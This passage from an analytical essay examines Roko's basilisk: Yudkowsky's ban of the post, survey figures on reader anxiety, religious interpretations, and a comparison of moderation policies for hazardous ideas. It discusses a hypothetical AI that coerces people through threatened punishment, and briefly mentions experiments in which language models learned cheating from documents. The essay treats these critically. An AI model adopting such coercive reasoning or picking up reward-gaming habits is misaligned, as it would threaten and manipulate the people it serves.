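A commenter under Bensinger's article replied that nobody hears about censorship that works, so the famous failures may be rare exceptions. On Reddit, moderators can delete a comment without notifying its author, who still sees it. The commenter said that a program on one large Reddit forum had removed every post about Tesla for more than a year before anyone noticed.

Suppression may not always fail, but a few large failures can outweigh many successes. Suppose an idea would reach 1,000 people if moderators left it alone, 100 if they banned it successfully, and 20,000 if the ban failed. A ban would reduce the average audience only if its chance of success were above about 95%. At 99%, the average audience would fall to 299. Yudkowsky's ban had much worse odds because he shouted at a well-known member during an active discussion, and everyone there could see that something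 had disappeared.

Bensinger argues that if Yudkowsky thought somebody might repair the argument, he should not have used it to teach people a lesson in public. If he didn't think so, in Bensinger's view, continuing the ban was a poor way to teach people to handle real hazards carefully.

The ban also removed much of the reassurance available to worried readers. According to RationalWiki, the comments under the original post contained extensive refutations, and the later discussions that moderators deleted were mostly counterarguments. Bostrom notes that when the danger comes from partial information, the remedy may be more information. This applies to the basilisk, because readers who knew only that an expert had banned the idea had good reason to think it more dangerous than it was. A RationalWiki editor who had been receiving emails from anxious readers later wrote that he had received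 none since starting the article on the basilisk.

Exceptions to a norm of open inquiry may also weaken it, a risk Bostrom calls a *norm hazard*. He points out that secrecy policies have often served the people who run them. Roko was criticising a proposal by Yudkowsky, who then deleted the post. There is no evidence that Yudkowsky wanted to protect his proposal, but people who couldn't read the post had no way to check.

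### The evidence on distress

The report of nightmares is second-hand and concerns one anonymous person. The nightmares began before the post, so they show that the idea can badly upset someone, but not that publishing it did so. In his deletion notice, Yudkowsky mentions harm to readers but doesn't say how many were harmed or how badly. The emails to RationalWiki are better evidence that some LessWrong readers were distressed, though nobody seems to have published a count.

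The 2016 survey gives the only substantial figures. Asked whether they had ever felt any sort of anxiety about the basilisk, 1,606 people answered:

| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Never anxious about it | 79.4% | 1,275 |
| Anxious, but only as part of worrying about everything | 11.8% | 189 |
| Anxious | 8.8% | 142 |

RationalWiki presents these answers as a sign of continuing concern six years after the post, but a person who felt uneasy for a moment in 2010 would also have answered yes. When asked whether they were worrying about it *now*, only 29 people said yes, and another 60 said yes but added that they worried about everything. Together, these two groups were 5.5% of those who answered.

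Respondents also reported the longest time they had spent worrying. Of 1,518 people, 714 had not worried, and 711 had worried for a few seconds, a minute or an hour. The remaining 93 had worried for a day or more, including 13 who had worried for at least a month. Four of those 13 chose "years". More people reported some time worrying than had reported any anxiety, so the answers evidently depended on the wording. They suggest that the worry was brief for most people and serious for a few. Respondents with anxiety disorders, especially obsessive-compulsive disorder, were considerably more likely to report anxiety about the basilisk.

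These percentages can't be applied to everyone who has heard the argument, because respondents chose whether to take part. People whom the idea had badly frightened may have left the community or avoided the survey, making the figures too low. People who care a lot about AI were probably more likely to take part than casual readers, making the figures too high for the general public. About 3,000 people took the survey, and roughly half answered the question about anxiety. Only eight refused to say whether they had heard of the basilisk but answered the first question after that section, so few participants seem to have skipped the subject out of fear. Some answers were probably jokes.

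In the survey, people who had worried about the basilisk were about twice as likely as others to have donated to Yudkowsky's institute. This may hint that fear makes people help, as a threatening AI would want. But people who worry about AI in general are more likely both to worry about the basilisk and to donate, so the figures don't show that the basilisk persuaded anyone to give.

### The episode as implicit religion

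In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, Singler examines both the argument and the community's reaction to it. She observes that the community's members openly aim to perfect human rationality and deride religion as its opposite. Yet they argued anxiously over a story in which a powerful judge punishes those who had done too little. She sees a tension between their declared atheism and this return to religious themes, and thinks it matters for the study of religion today because people usually regard AI research as secular.

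RationalWiki makes a cruder comparison, advising readers to replace "artificial intelligence" with "God" and "acausal trade" with "prayer". Bensinger thinks people misunderstood Roko's argument partly because they were tempted to reduce strange ideas to the nearest religious theme. That is a fair objection to RationalWiki's treatment, but it doesn't necessarily undermine Singler's interpretation. She is describing how people imagine a superintelligence, and someone can imagine it as a godlike being while rejecting Roko's argument.

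Her reading may also help explain why the ban attracted so much attention. The story of a founder who forbids his followers to discuss a punishing god is familiar, and journalists could tell it without explaining any decision theory. They would have had much less to write about if a technical-looking error had been deleted without comment.

### Comparing four policies

A moderator or author can allow open discussion, publish the idea only with a rebuttal, quietly avoid promoting it, or visibly ban it. The effects of each choice depend on whether any variant of the idea is sound, meaning that a later agent would gain by punishing people who have heard it.

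| Policy | If the idea is false | If some variant is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Open discussion | frightens some readers, but lets others find the flaws | spreads the danger and invites people to complete the argument |
| Discussion with rebuttal | frightens fewer people and corrects false accounts | gives false reassurance and may show what needs repairing |
| Quiet non-promotion | few people hear it, but those who think of it alone get little help | keeps the number of hearers low, but may leave AI developers unwarned |
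| Visible ban | attracts readers and removes the rebuttals | protects people if it holds, and advertises the danger if it doesn't |

If the idea is new and nobody has yet found a convincing flaw, quiet non-promotion is the best of the four options. The author can easily reduce its main drawback by showing the idea privately to a few people who can check it or who might build the AI in question. She should not announce that she has a dangerous secret, because that would attract the same curiosity as a ban. If her colleagues find a flaw and the idea starts to circulate anyway, they will have a rebuttal ready.

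Roko's basilisk has been famous for more than a decade, so avoiding the subject can no longer keep people from hearing of it. Discussing it with a rebuttal is better than staying silent, even if there is some chance that a variant is sound. An article explaining that people who hear the argument cannot inspect the later agent's code doesn't give them the code, so it leaves them no more exposed to the threat than before. The danger would be greater if somebody found a way for people to verify a particular AI's punishment policy. A writer could keep the details of such a method private and still explain why the 2010 argument fails.

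How a rebuttal presents the idea also matters. Bostrom uses the term *evocation hazard* for the risk that a vivid description will set off mental reactions that a dry one would not. Since a few readers may worry for months, a writer should give the reasons for doubt early and leave out lurid descriptions of torture. Language models may also learn from published text, and the experiments with documents about cheating suggest that even a rebuttal can teach them a way of thinking. The effect is worth testing, but one more rebuttal would add little to the many discussions of the basilisk already online.
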